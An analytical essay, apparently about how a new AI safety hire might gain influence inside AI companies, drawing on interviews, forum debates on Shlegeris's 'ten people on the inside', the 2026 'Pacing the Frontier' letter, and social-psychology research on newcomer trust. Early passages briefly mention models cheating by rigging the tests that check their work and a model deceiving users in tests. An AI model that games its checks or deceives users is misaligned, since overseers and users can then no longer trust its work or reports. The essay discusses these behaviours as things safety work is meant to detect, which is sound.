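A senior ally can ask for less when the newcomer's code is already finished. If Ruth's head of safety goes to the product team with only an idea, he is asking them to take busy engineers off other work to build something that might not help. If Ruth has already built and tested it, he is asking them to accept a pull request, a proposed change to shared code that a reviewer can check without knowing anything about Ruth.

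Nanda also looks for people who want the same technique for other reasons. Models sometimes cheat at a task, for example by rigging the test meant to check their work. A product team wants to catch this because cheating makes a model less useful to customers. A safety team wants to catch it too, and might later use the monitor that catches it to look for more dangerous behaviour. Once the monitor is running, the safety team only has to ask for a small addition to something the company already does, and the product team doesn't have to share Ruth's fears.

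Shah, who leads DeepMind's work on the safety of advanced AI, told Wiblin in December 2025 that even sensible changes are hard to make because Google has to produce a single set of weights for a model such as Gemini and run it on a single system. That model has to follow instructions, behave safely, answer quickly, speak many languages and meet perhaps 100 such requirements in all. When engineers change something to help it meet one requirement, they can unexpectedly make it worse at meeting others.

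Suppose, to use invented figures, that a safety change has a 2 per cent chance of harming each of the other 99 requirements, independently. The chance that it harms at least one is 86 per cent. If the chance for each requirement is only half a per cent, the chance of harming at least one is still 39 per cent. A product team with nothing against safety may therefore turn down a good safeguard because it can't tell what else the safeguard would break.

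Shah says DeepMind can therefore make only a few of the many helpful safety improvements at a time. He thinks the company does care, and points out that it was paying for a safety team well before he joined, when it didn't need to. But he advises people who want a change to treat an AI company as if it were apathetic, by setting out exactly what it needs to do and showing that this won't hurt anything else it cares about.

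All this has changed the kind of person Shah needs. His team has plenty of ideas, and over the previous year or two it had come to need people who will get the obvious solution into the product more than people who want to find the ideal one and write a paper about it. That means more software engineering relative to machine learning research. He still values research judgement, because somebody has to design a fair test of whether a safeguard works.

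Nanda describes a small engineering team at DeepMind that speeds up everyone else's safety research, and says a good engineer can have a large effect there without knowing much about research or machine learning. This should encourage some late entrants, but the skill he has in mind is finding one's way around an enormous body of code written by hundreds of people. He thinks that is hard to learn outside a large technology company, so a new graduate wouldn't have it. In September 2025, Nanda expected AI to take much longer to automate this skill than to automate simpler programming, and a newcomer who relies on it for the next few years is depending on that forecast.

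Bilal Chughtai, in *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, adds that a result has a shorter path to use inside a company. An outsider's result affects a model only if the people who build that model read it, think it is good enough to change what they are doing, and use it. Ruth's manager can take her result straight to those people. Chughtai thinks this matters more if powerful AI is close, because outside ideas then have less time to reach the companies.

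He adds that the advantage may be smaller than it seems, because far more people want these jobs than the companies can hire. Ruth's company might have filled her post with somebody nearly as good, and her contribution would then be only the difference between the two.

The value of another implementer also depends on why so few changes get through. Suppose a company manages three safety changes per model. If the safety team is short of engineers, Ruth might raise that to four. If the product team will tolerate only three, her change displaces a colleague's, and she helps only if hers is better. Shah's account is consistent with both explanations, since he wants more implementers but also says everyone is busy and each change takes a long time.

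Ruth's evidence might influence larger decisions than her code can. In *Ryan Greenblatt's shortform*, a thread of brief posts, Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, doubts that ordinary employees can sway high-stakes decisions by pressuring Anthropic's leaders, but he thinks experimental results could change the leaders' minds. If Ruth caught a model deceiving its users in a test that others could repeat, her head of safety could show the chief executive the results rather than offer only his own opinion.

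### A small group with little political capital

Ruth's company may have no influential head of safety for her to support. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris, who also works at Redwood Research, imagines such a company. It is in a great hurry and occasionally talks about the risks of AI, but it doesn't take seriously the danger that its own models will turn against it, though ten of its employees do. He finds it alarmingly plausible that at least one leading company will be like this, especially if transformative AI comes soon.

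The company is informal, so the ten are fairly free to start projects without asking. But they have little political capital, and they keep their jobs only as long as the company finds it easier to let them carry on than to fire them.

Whatever the ten do therefore has to use little computing power, because nobody will give them a large share of the company's. It also has to cause everyone else little inconvenience. Suppose a safeguard adds ten minutes to an engineer's day. The engineer complains, a manager who has a product to ship takes the engineer's side, and somebody removes the safeguard. The ten can make their own work as complicated as they like, as long as it doesn't make work harder for people outside their team.

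Shlegeris believes that ten thoughtful people could substantially reduce the risk from such a company. By the same reasoning, a newcomer matters most where few colleagues share her worries. One commenter on the post, who had talked to many people leaving AI companies, usually advised them to stay if the company had very few safety staff. The commenter expected an extra person at Anthropic to add much less, because many people there would already try to add reasonable safeguards.

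Other commenters questioned how much the ten could do. Shlegeris sometimes imagined them with 3 per cent of the company's computing power, though they would be only 1 per cent of roughly 1,000 researchers. The commenter who had persuaded him to raise his figure to 3 per cent reasoned that some of the group's projects would look sensible to colleagues for several different reasons, so the group would get more than a proportional share.

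Shah joined the discussion and argued for a lower figure. He started from 1 per cent and cut it to about 0.3 per cent, partly because safety staff need less computing power than the teams that make models more capable, and partly because the company would presumably find their work less useful. He would allow a well-selected group about 1 per cent. If the company had 100,000 chips, an average researcher would have 100. Each of the ten would have 300 on Shlegeris's figure and 30 on Shah's figure of 0.3 per cent.

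Another commenter thought 3 per cent was probably more than OpenAI had promised, and then failed to give, its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI much more capable than people. A careless company would hardly give more than that to people working on a problem it didn't care about. Shah didn't think the number mattered much, because he believes people can do useful safety work with 0.3 per cent.

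He objected far more strongly to the idea that the ten could work without disrupting anyone else's work. He thought almost nothing useful could be done that way, since even asking a colleague for information takes up the colleague's time. He later allowed that the group could check afterward how staff had been using the company's models, which would disrupt some work but probably not much.

One respondent accused Shah of generalising from Google, whose systems are more complicated than most. Shah granted that this was possible, but he was willing to bet that more Anthropic and OpenAI employees would agree than disagree that information flows badly by default in any fast-moving organisation of over 1,000 people.

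This disagreement is partly about what work the ten would do. Shah works on getting changes into a product Google sells to the public. The ten would mostly deal with models that only the company's own staff use, where fewer requirements apply and a mistake upsets fewer people. Even there, if Shah is broadly right, each safeguard will burden some colleague, and the group will have to choose carefully whom to annoy and how often.

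The commenters agreed more about who the ten would have to be. Zac said Shlegeris far overestimated the influence and resources of safety staff at such a company. Shah agreed, and expected ten randomly picked safety researchers to accomplish little, though ten well-chosen ones might do something. A commenter defending Shlegeris conceded that at least some of the ten would need more drive and political skill than most safety researchers have.

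Barnes's doubts about technical people who try to steer companies therefore still apply here, but less strongly. A trusted adviser needs political skill herself, but Ruth can do without it if one or two others in her group of ten have it.

Commenters also described how the company could shut the group out. It might keep its teams apart, or decide that people with these worries cause trouble and stop hiring them. Once AI could do most of the work, the company might leave the most dangerous projects to a few trusted people. Nobody in the discussion offered a real example of such a group succeeding or failing, so the argument rests on each person's sense of how companies behave, which in Shah's case comes from years on a large company's safety team.

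### Acting together

On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They didn't ask for a slowdown yet or request anything from their employers.

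The letter had 1,134 signatories on its first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of that day's list, has 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones. The total had reached 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026).

thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, argues that the modest request made this support possible. People could sign without agreeing on how great the danger is or whether the time to slow down has come. Nanda signed because he thinks a coordinated change of pace might become necessary and would take preparation. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the signatories had paid too much for agreement. He suspected that the phrase "emerging risks" would make readers think of recent hacking incidents, when some of the people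 signing had in mind the end of humanity.

thezvi reproduces an estimate by Andrew Trask that the signatories made up 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Trask took the staff numbers from LinkedIn. His figure for OpenAI is probably too low, because LinkedIn listed 10,473 people there at a time when the company reportedly planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year. thezvi noticed that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was conspicuously missing, which matters if Rogero is right that the most reckless company sets the pace.

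Many of the signatories already had power. They included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government, and Anthropic pointed out that its own research, published a month earlier, had shown the need for such tools. An Anthropic employee who signed was therefore agreeing with her chief executive rather than pressing him to change his mind, though she may have helped him persuade other people.

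It is also unclear how far the employees were acting on their own. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* credits two organisations, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, with much of the work. The post gives perhaps a 30 per cent chance to a rumour that OpenAI and Anthropic were behind the letter and let these groups front it to make it look more grassroots. The rumour also claims that Amodei held off signing for the same reason. That part is wrong, since SiliconANGLE reported his signature on the first day.

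Several companies have since slowed down or proposed ways to do so, but each step has other explanations. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in a week before the letter. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The day after the letter appeared, thezvi was already writing about that pause, so the letter can hardly have caused it.

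The public debate changed again in September, when Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) attributes the change to that essay and to the rivals who quickly agreed with it. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) also suggests that a new phase began with the essay. The support of 546 of his employees, who had signed a letter, may have encouraged Amodei to write the essay, but he had signed the letter too, so their support and his essay could have the same cause.

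thezvi reports in *AI #196* that in late November OpenAI published a measure of how well its models had learned to predict text over the years, and proposed that companies use it for pacing. This is perhaps the closest match to what the signatories wanted. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, had written beside his signature that he would like companies to start designing such mechanisms before the government got involved.

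Then on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), he said that the company needed stronger safeguards and that no safety incident had caused the delay. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from making models more capable to safety, security and compliance work, although smaller research projects continued. This went well beyond what the signatories had requested.

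The government they addressed has been less receptive. President Trump strongly opposes pacing and binding rules, according to 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, which came out after the November 2026 elections. Support for action has grown in Congress, but the article attributes this mainly to the Hugging Face hacks and the resignation of one researcher, Jacob Coxon. The White House now has a Super Intelligence Force, but its job, according to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*, is to plan responses to threats from advanced AI, which is different from building tools to slow AI development.

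None of these accounts names the letter as a cause, though it could still have had an effect that is hard to observe. Schulman said he signed to help create common knowledge, meaning that people who worry about the pace would know that others do too, and that the others know it. An executive might find it easier to propose a delay after learning that a thousand people at rival companies want that option. thezvi became more hopeful partly because of the letter's likely impact and partly because it showed how many people already felt this way, but only the impact would be an achievement of the signatories.

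Employees have had a clearer effect on at least one major decision. OpenAI's board removed Altman in 2023, but he returned, which Chughtai attributes to the support of the staff. But they were backing a chief executive who wanted to stay, and opposing one is harder and takes more political capital. In 2026 nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI urged their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on AI use. Both companies were then reportedly negotiating to accept an arrangement that Anthropic had refused (TechRadar, *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*). An employee who signed that letter had more reason to worry about her manager's reaction than one who signed *Pacing the Frontier* alongside her chief executive.

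### Who still has to agree

Whichever of these Ruth chooses, someone with authority still has to agree. If she works through her head of safety, she also needs him to trust her, because he won't risk his reputation on results he doubts. His trust is easier to earn than the chief executive's, since he sees her every week and can ask a colleague to repeat her tests. Suppose earning his trust takes six months and earning the chief executive's takes 30. If the decision window closes after 24 months, she would have 18 months to supply evidence and code through him, but she wouldn't have time to become an adviser to the chief executive.

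In return she gives up control over what happens to her work. The head of safety decides which results to use and what to request. If he thinks a release is safe and Ruth doesn't, her evidence may not reach the company's leaders. If he resigns, as senior safety staff at OpenAI did in 2024, she loses her way of reaching them. The company could also use her work as publicity. Chughtai warns that a company may advertise safety research that does nothing to make its models safer.

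Ruth's help is most useful when a leader can check it. When the evidence is ambiguous, as it can be when deciding whether to hold back a flagship model, the chief executive still relies on someone he trusts. Ruth can give that person better evidence, but she can't make the judgement for them.

The ten people in Shlegeris's scenario need less approval at first because they rely on their managers' indifference, which ends as soon as they ask for something expensive. They could run a cheap safeguard for a year without the chief executive hearing of it, but they couldn't stop a training run unnoticed.

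Even a leader who agrees can change course later. Shah told 80,000 Hours that a company can get out of a published commitment if it wants to. His example was Anthropic, which replaced some of the firm promises in its safety policy with weaker language. Shah thought most of those changes were sensible, since the best safety measures change as research advances. Ruth's head of safety may therefore have to win the same argument again with each new model.

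Amodei did not need votes in Congress to delay Anthropic's next model, but the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* need agreement from outside their companies. If Trump vetoed a bill on pacing, Congress could override him only with 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. By 80,000 Hours' count of the election results, the Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives. Even if all of them voted for the bill, an override would need 11 more senators and up to 40 more representatives.

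## What research on newcomers says about how long trust takes

The six months Ruth needed to earn her manager's trust and the 30 she needed to earn the chief executive's were invented. Psychologists and management researchers have studied how people gain influence in ordinary groups, mostly in short experiments with students. Their results suggest what would make trust take more or less time to earn at an AI company, but they aren't enough to estimate how many months it would take.

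### Credit for competence and conformity

Groups expect their leaders to uphold the group's norms, yet leaders are also the people most able to change them. The psychologist Edwin Hollander (1958) explained why in *Conformity, Status, and Idiosyncrasy Credit*. Members first earn the group's goodwill, which he called idiosyncrasy credit, by doing good work and behaving as the others expect. They can later spend this credit, which is much like political capital, by departing from those expectations without being punished. The group no longer sees someone who runs out of credit as a member.

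Competence at the group's main work adds to a person's credit, and so do qualities unrelated to that work, such as friendliness. Status outside the group also counts, which can help a newcomer. Hollander thought competence would matter most in groups formed to get something done, and likeability in groups that are mainly social. By that reasoning, Ruth should gain more credit at an AI company from a good test than from being likeable.

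He also proposed that a respected member loses fewer credits than a marginal one for the same departure from the group's norms. Suppose that questioning a launch uses up two of a veteran's 100 credits and ten of Ruth's 20. The veteran still has nearly all of his, but Ruth has only enough left to do it once more.

The paper contains no data and no time scale. For simplicity, Hollander assumed that everyone had belonged to the group since it began, so the paper doesn't cover people who join later. He suspected that time in the group did affect credit, but probably not linearly.

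Two years later he reported an experiment in *Competence and Conformity in the Acceptance of Influence* (1960) that comes closer to Ruth's situation. He placed a confederate, someone secretly working for him, in small groups of male engineering students. Over 15 rounds, each group had to agree on a choice in a kind of puzzle and then learned how well it had done. The confederate's suggestions were nearly always right, but he also broke the group's agreed procedures, for instance by speaking out of turn or questioning majority rule. In some groups he did this from the start, and in others only after following the rules for a while.

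The confederate's influence grew over the rounds as the students saw how often he was right. But they accepted fewer of his suggestions if he broke the rules early than if he followed them at first. Breaking the rules did him little harm once he had a record.

A hire who objects in her first month can therefore expect her objection to count for less than it would later, and to hurt her standing more. But the confederate offended the group by ignoring its procedures. His suggestions about the puzzle, which were his contribution to the work, won the students over. Ruth can report a flaw in the model through the usual channel in her first month and lose nothing by it. If she sends the same finding to the whole company because she thinks her manager is too slow, she is behaving more like the confederate who broke the rules early.

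Hollander pointed out that people can break a norm because they have misread it. A new safety hire may do this because she has had little time to learn what her colleagues expect. They may punish the mistake anyway, since they see what she did but not what she intended.

What Ruth's colleagues expect of her also depends on her job. Hollander distinguished what a group expects of everyone from what it expects of someone in a particular role, and noted that a leader who plays it safe can lose status if the group wants innovation. If Ruth's company hired her to find dangerous flaws, her colleagues expect her to find some, and she could lose credit by staying quiet. Her job probably doesn't include telling the chief executive when to launch, so she would need credit to do that.

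Later, in *Leadership Dynamics*, Hollander (1978) called competence the main initial source of credit. He also thought groups tolerate a leader's unusual behaviour at first but are quicker to blame the leader if it turns out badly. This is a problem for a safety researcher, since colleagues can see what the company lost through a delay more easily than what the delay prevented.

### Wanting the group to succeed

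Competence and good manners may not be enough if colleagues doubt that a person is on their side. Hollander thought a leader could depart from the group's expectations of a leader only if members believed the leader sincerely wanted to belong. *Contemporary Trends in the Analysis of Leadership Processes* (Hollander and Julian, 1968) reviewed some evidence for this. In one study, Nelson questioned 72 men who had spent twelve months together in the Antarctic. The men they liked most as leaders had much in common with those they liked most as followers. The main difference was that the leaders seemed more strongly motivated toward the group.

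The Antarctic study looked at men who lived together for a year, which makes it more relevant than most laboratory work. It doesn't show that motivation caused the esteem, because a man whom everyone already admired might have found it easier to be enthusiastic about the group. It also doesn't show when during the year the men formed their opinions.

Hollander and Julian also cite a study in which adolescent boys rated helpfulness as the most important trait in someone who could influence them. This fits the advice that Ruth should help the product team fix the flaws she finds, and it is also relevant to the benevolence that leaders look for before they trust someone.

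But she has to help the same group she wants to influence. *Rebels with a cause?*, a set of psychology studies, found that people who break norms generally lose prestige. The exception was people who broke a norm of the wider community to keep a norm of their own group. Their fellow group members saw them as prestigious and fit to have influence.

Ruth belongs to a company and perhaps also to a circle of friends outside it who worry about AI. If she breaks a company norm out of loyalty to those friends, they may admire her while her colleagues trust her less. If she defends an unpopular company decision to them, they may think less of her, and her colleagues may trust her sooner. But her colleagues' trust would come partly from her taking their side, and she might find it harder to oppose them later.

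### Dissenting from the start

An alternative to conforming first and objecting later is to dissent consistently from the start. In a 1969 experiment described in the textbook chapter *Conformity and Deviance*, Moscovici, Lage and Naffrechoux showed 36 blue slides to groups of six, each including two confederates, and asked each person to name the colour. The other four said "green" in 8.42 per cent of their answers when the confederates called every slide green, but in only 1.25 per cent when the confederates called 24 of the slides green.

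With four people judging 36 slides, that is about twelve "green" answers per group in one case and about two in the other. The confederates were wrong, had shown no competence and had earned no credit, but they had some influence simply because they never wavered. That influence lasted. People who had heard them were later more inclined to call ambiguous blue-green slides green when judging alone.

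This is a problem for a newcomer who plans to save up her credit. If Ruth says nothing about the danger for a year and then asks for a delay, her colleagues may wonder why she has changed her mind. She could avoid this by stating her view calmly when someone asks, repeating it in the same terms for as long as she holds it, and picking few fights. The experiments don't test that combination, but they don't rule it out.

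Dissenters still usually lose. According to *Conformity and Deviance*, research with mock juries suggests that the majority gets its way about 90 per cent of the time and the minority about 5 per cent. Dissent can also hurt a person's standing in the group. In a 1951 experiment, Schachter had clubs of strangers discuss for 45 minutes what to do with a juvenile delinquent. In each club, one confederate argued against the majority throughout, one agreed with it, and one disagreed at first but gradually came round. When members then nominated people for committees, they tended to put the persistent dissenter on the lowly correspondence committee and keep that person off the executive. They treated the confederate who came round just as favourably as the one who had agreed all along.

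The clubs evidently forgave early disagreement that ended in agreement. Ruth could therefore argue against a decision in her first month and lose little trust if she then accepts the outcome. But if she still thinks the decision is dangerous, she would have to stop arguing against it to be forgiven.

*Conformity and Deviance* also draws on the sociologist Robert Merton to distinguish innovators, who share the group's goal but want to reach it another way, from rebels, who want the group to adopt a different goal. Groups generally tolerate innovators much more readily. Ruth is an innovator if she proposes a better way to release a safe model. But if she says the company shouldn't build the model at all, most of her colleagues will see her as a rebel however politely she puts it, and another year of good work may not change that.

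How much her colleagues have at stake matters too. Trost, Maass and Kenrick gave students arguments for a compulsory final exam and attributed them to either a majority or a minority of students on campus. When the exam would begin in nine years, after they had left, the students found the minority's case more persuasive. When it would begin in one year and affect their own graduation, they thought harder about the minority's case, but mostly about reasons to reject it. An engineer who has worked on a model for a year and owns shares in the company is more like the students who would have to take the exam.

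Even an unsuccessful dissenter can improve a group's thinking. Nemeth and Wachtler asked people to find a hidden figure in several drawings, some of them difficult. Participants who heard two confederates give an unusual answer were more likely to find other correct answers for themselves than those who heard four do so. Ruth can likewise help without winning the argument or anyone's trust if her objection leads another engineer to look for a flaw that neither of them had suspected.

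### The middle years

The pressure to conform may be greatest just when a newcomer has begun to succeed. Phillips (2001) describes studies in which people of middle status conformed most. People at the top feel secure enough to defy convention, and people at the bottom also feel free to do so. Those in between value their place in the group but aren't sure of keeping it.

If AI companies follow this pattern, Ruth may be bolder in her third month than in her third year. By her third year, she has a good title, a manager who relies on her, and some prospect of joining the leaders' circle. She has also built up the credit she meant to use, but she has more to lose by using it. A plan to conform until she is secure could easily fail at this stage, because the next promotion is always a reason to wait. This is one way the capture Rogero warned about could happen without anyone changing her beliefs.

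### Trust within days or weeks

But some teams have no time to build trust through experience, so their members have to start out trusting one another. *Swift Trust and Temporary Groups* (1996), by Debra Meyerson, Karl Weick and Roderick Kramer, considers film crews, cockpit crews and other teams whose members may never have met before and must depend on one another at once. A film director trusts a stranger to operate the camera because the stranger is a camera operator, somebody reputable hired him, and he will want to work again.

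Swift trust is a theory based on examples. It explains why Ruth's colleagues would probably accept her test results in her first week, since the company hired her to run tests and they know what a tester does. This kind of trust depends on clear roles and covers only what a person in that role normally does. On a film set, for example, trust in a new camera operator doesn't extend to deciding whether to make the film. An AI company has a role for a person who tests models, but a newcomer can seldom step into a role that lets them stop a launch because of their doubts.

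Someone whose profession already includes that authority is an exception. A pilot can refuse to fly a plane she thinks is unsafe, even if the airline doesn't know her well. An outside auditor or a head of security would need less personal trust if an AI company gave them a similar power. OpenAI's 2025 rules don't give safety staff this power.

Relations with a boss can also form quickly. Jennifer Nahrgang, Frederick Morgeson and Remus Ilies, in *The Development of Leader-Member Exchanges* (2009), followed newly formed pairs of leaders and team members over their first weeks. At first, leaders got on better with outgoing members, and members got on better with agreeable leaders. As the weeks went by, each side's opinion of the other came to depend on how well the other performed.

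This is encouraging for a competent newcomer with a quiet manner, because a cool first impression doesn't have to last. It also suggests that six months is a cautious estimate of how long Ruth needs to build a good working relationship with her manager. But her manager may work well with her before trusting her enough to let her influence decisions.

How colleagues receive Ruth's first contributions could affect how much she says later. Hollander and Julian describe a 1958 experiment by Pepinsky, Hemphill and Shevitz in which people who had seldom tried to lead became far more active once the group supported their statements, while people who had been very active went quiet when the group disagreed with them. If Ruth's team dismisses her first two suggestions, she may stop making any, and her manager could conclude that she has little to offer.

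### When a group takes up a newcomer's idea

A group's recent history can matter as much as the newcomer's. In *Minority Influence in Work Teams* (2004), Hoon-Seok Choi and John Levine gave small teams of students a simulated air-surveillance task. Some teams chose their own strategy and others were assigned one. After the teams had worked for a time and learned whether they were doing well or badly, a newcomer replaced one member and proposed a different strategy. The newcomer worked for the researchers and made the same suggestion every time. Teams were more likely to adopt it if they had been failing, or if they hadn't chosen the old strategy themselves.

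Both conditions are about the team, so the newcomer gained influence without having had time to earn credit. A safety hire could look for similar openings. Engineers who must follow another department's testing procedure may welcome a better one. But a company's founders chose its overall strategy, and while revenue is growing fast they have little reason to think the strategy is failing. Ruth should therefore expect a warmer reception for a new test than for a new view of whether to race.

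Failure can change this for a while. Hollander reports an experiment in which twelve groups of four male students worked on the problems of an imaginary city. Each group had an elected or an appointed leader and heard that it had done well or badly. Members gave an elected leader more influence after bad news and less after good news. Hollander thought that members supported the leader in a crisis and that success made them more confident in their own judgement.

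In a second experiment, some groups changed leaders after the news. A newly elected leader gained influence only briefly, and the group removed him if it saw no sign of improvement. If people start listening to an adviser after an accident, the adviser may likewise have only a short time to produce something useful.

The members had chosen these leaders, whereas Ruth would be neither elected nor in charge. Still, the results are consistent with Choi and Levine's and with Nanda's advice to prepare a solution before a crisis.

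Whether a group sees the newcomer as one of its own also matters. In *Knowledge Transfer Between Groups via Personnel Rotation* (2005), Aimée Kane, Linda Argote and John Levine had groups of students make paper sailboats on a small production line. A member then moved to another group, bringing a different folding method that was sometimes better than the group's own and sometimes worse. The researchers had led some groups to feel that they and the newcomer belonged to one larger group, and others to feel separate from the newcomer.

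Groups were most likely to switch to a newcomer's method when it was better than their own and they shared an identity with the newcomer. Groups that felt separate from the newcomer often passed up a better method. Shared identity seems to have made people willing to look at the method closely enough to judge it, rather than accept whatever the newcomer proposed.

Ruth might get that attention sooner if she sat with the product team and worked on its deadlines than if she belonged to a separate safety department that sent it requests. But people can judge a method for folding paper boats by counting the boats. A team that sees Ruth as one of its own may still be unable to tell whether her safeguard would stop a determined attacker.

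### From a manager to the chief executive

Hollander argued that a person has a separate credit balance in every group they belong to. Ruth could have a lot of credit in her own team and none in the executive meeting, where nobody has seen her work. The research on newcomers is mostly about people who meet face to face, as she and her manager do. Much less of it is about how trust passes up through several layers of a company.

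If Ruth spends two hours a week with her manager, she will have spent 100 hours with him after 50 working weeks. If she meets the chief executive for one hour every three months, reaching 100 hours will take 25 years. That is too slow for her to earn his trust through meetings alone, so other people have to tell him about her. Her manager can recommend her to the head of safety, who can bring her to a meeting where her results matter, but each of them will pass on only part of what they know.

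How a manager treats disagreement can also help or hinder her. Hollander and Julian describe role-playing experiments by Maier and Hoffman with groups of four. Groups made distinctly worse decisions when the discussion leader saw dissenters as problem subordinates, and found many more innovative solutions when the leader saw disagreement as a source of ideas. If Ruth has offers from two teams, the manager's attitude to dissent could matter more to her than the team's place on the organisation chart.

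Trust that a leader grants quickly can be fragile. Hollander describes an experiment in which groups of four men prepared a defence for a fellow student accused of cheating, and one of them presented it to an outside authority. Some groups had elected their spokesman, and others had one appointed. Members accepted an appointed spokesman if he seemed competent at the start or got a good result. They were more likely to reject an elected one if he seemed incompetent at the start or got a bad result.

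An adviser picked personally by the chief executive is like the elected spokesman in one respect, because the person who granted the trust can take it back. If the comparison holds, the chief executive might listen to her after a few months and stop after her first bad call. An employee the company assigned to brief him would start with less influence, but he might judge her less harshly. The experiment involved students and a single task, so it is only weak evidence of how executives treat their advisers.

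### From student groups to billion-dollar decisions

Hollander and Julian warned in 1968 that laboratory groups are short-lived and exist only for the experiment. Members know that they will probably never work together again, so they risk little by accepting or ignoring a stranger's idea. At an AI company, people remember for years who was right and who was difficult. That could make newcomers more cautious than the students were, and it could make a good record worth more.

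The students also risked almost nothing by folding a paper boat differently, and Mayer and colleagues argued that trust has to exceed the risk a person perceives. None of these experiments measured influence over a decision worth billions of dollars. A team that changes its strategy at a newcomer's suggestion in a simulation might need months of evidence before doing the same with a flagship model.

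The experiments also mostly measure influence over equals. The engineering students in the 1960 experiment could outvote the confederate, but none of them was his boss or had built a company on the opposite opinion. A chief executive has heard from many clever people who wanted him to do something else, and he has a strong incentive to continue with his plans.

Perhaps the most important difference is how soon people learn who was right. Hollander's confederate could prove himself 15 times in one session because the group heard its result after every round. If Ruth's company releases a major model every four months, 15 releases would take five years, and she would see only six in a 24-month decision window.

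She could get more rounds by making smaller predictions. If she writes down each week what a test will show before her colleagues run it, she will have 15 results in under four months. This would show her team whether she understands how models fail, but not whether she can judge when a company should stop.

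## How long it took actual safety staff to gain influence

The careers of real safety staff should be a better guide than student experiments to how long a new hire needs before an AI company acts on her advice, but few of these careers have documented dates. The table covers nine people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The lag is the number of months from a person's first day to the first major decision that a public record links to them. A cell is empty if there is no firm record, but the person may still have had influence.

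| Person and company | Joined | Outside standing | Entry role | First documented influence on a major decision | Lag in months | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | January 2021 | Alignment researcher at DeepMind | Head of alignment research | Promise of computing power for Superalignment, July 2023 | 30 | Resigned in May 2024 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI | 2022 | Writer on AI forecasting | Governance researcher | | | Left in April 2024 |
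| Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI | 2021 | | Safety analyst | | | Head of safety systems after three years; leaving in July 2026 |
| Saachi Jain, OpenAI | | Doctorate from MIT | | | | Interim head of safety systems from July 2026 |
| Dylan Scandinaro, OpenAI | Early 2026 | Safety work at Anthropic | Head of preparedness | | | |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | | Interpretability researcher, formerly at Anthropic | Individual researcher | | | Team lead within months |
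| Rohin Shah, Google DeepMind | | | | | | Head of AGI alignment and safety by December 2025 |
| Holden Karnofsky, Anthropic | January 2025 | Co-founder of GiveWell and Open Philanthropy; married to Anthropic's president | Adviser on the Responsible Scaling Policy | Version 3.0 of that policy, February 2026 | 13 | |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | About May 2026 | | Researcher | | | Resigned after about four months |

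Only Leike and Karnofsky have a known lag between being hired and gaining influence, and neither figure exactly measures how long it took them to earn trust. Leaders may have listened to them long before anyone wrote about it. Or the leaders may have had their own reasons for the decision, and so may not have been deferring to anyone.

### Jan Leike and the promised computing power

Leike came to OpenAI from DeepMind, where he had worked on training AI systems with human feedback. OpenAI hired him to lead its alignment research, so he started with seniority as well as a track record.

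In July 2023, OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, which Leike led with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, board member and chief scientist of the company. The team gave itself four years to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI promised it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had already secured.

The promise was less generous than it sounds, because it didn't cover computing power that OpenAI acquired later. If the company had 100,000 chips in July 2023, the team's 20 per cent share would be 20,000. If the company had 400,000 chips two years later, that would be only 5 per cent of the total. The wording could also mean that the team would use up its 20 per cent over the four years, averaging 5 per cent of the original amount each year.

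Leike resigned in May 2024, ten months after the announcement. He wrote publicly that he had for some time disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities, and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. That month, unnamed people who knew the team told *Fortune* that OpenAI had never delivered the promised share. Sutskever left the same week as Leike, and OpenAI broke up the team.

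By Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust, this is a doubtful case of influence. OpenAI's leaders risked little by announcing the promise and would have risked much more by handing over chips that their product teams wanted. If trust means accepting the larger risk, Leike may never have had enough of it, and the 30 months measure only how long he took to get a promise.

Leike may have got the promise because of his co-leader, Sutskever, who had been at OpenAI since it began and could raise the matter with the board himself. In November 2023, Sutskever voted to remove Altman, who soon returned. If Leike's influence depended on Sutskever, it probably shrank then, through no fault of Leike's.

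Leike joined Anthropic the same month he left OpenAI. He kept his reputation, but he had to earn the trust of new leaders.

### Holden Karnofsky and the Responsible Scaling Policy

Karnofsky's case has the clearest dates, most of which he gives in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes how the company will handle catastrophic risks from its models. About a year later, Karnofsky began spending a lot of time advising the company on the policy, and in January 2025 he joined full-time with the policy as his main job. He pushed for a rewrite for about a year and led the work on it. Anthropic released the new version, 3.0, on 24 February 2026.

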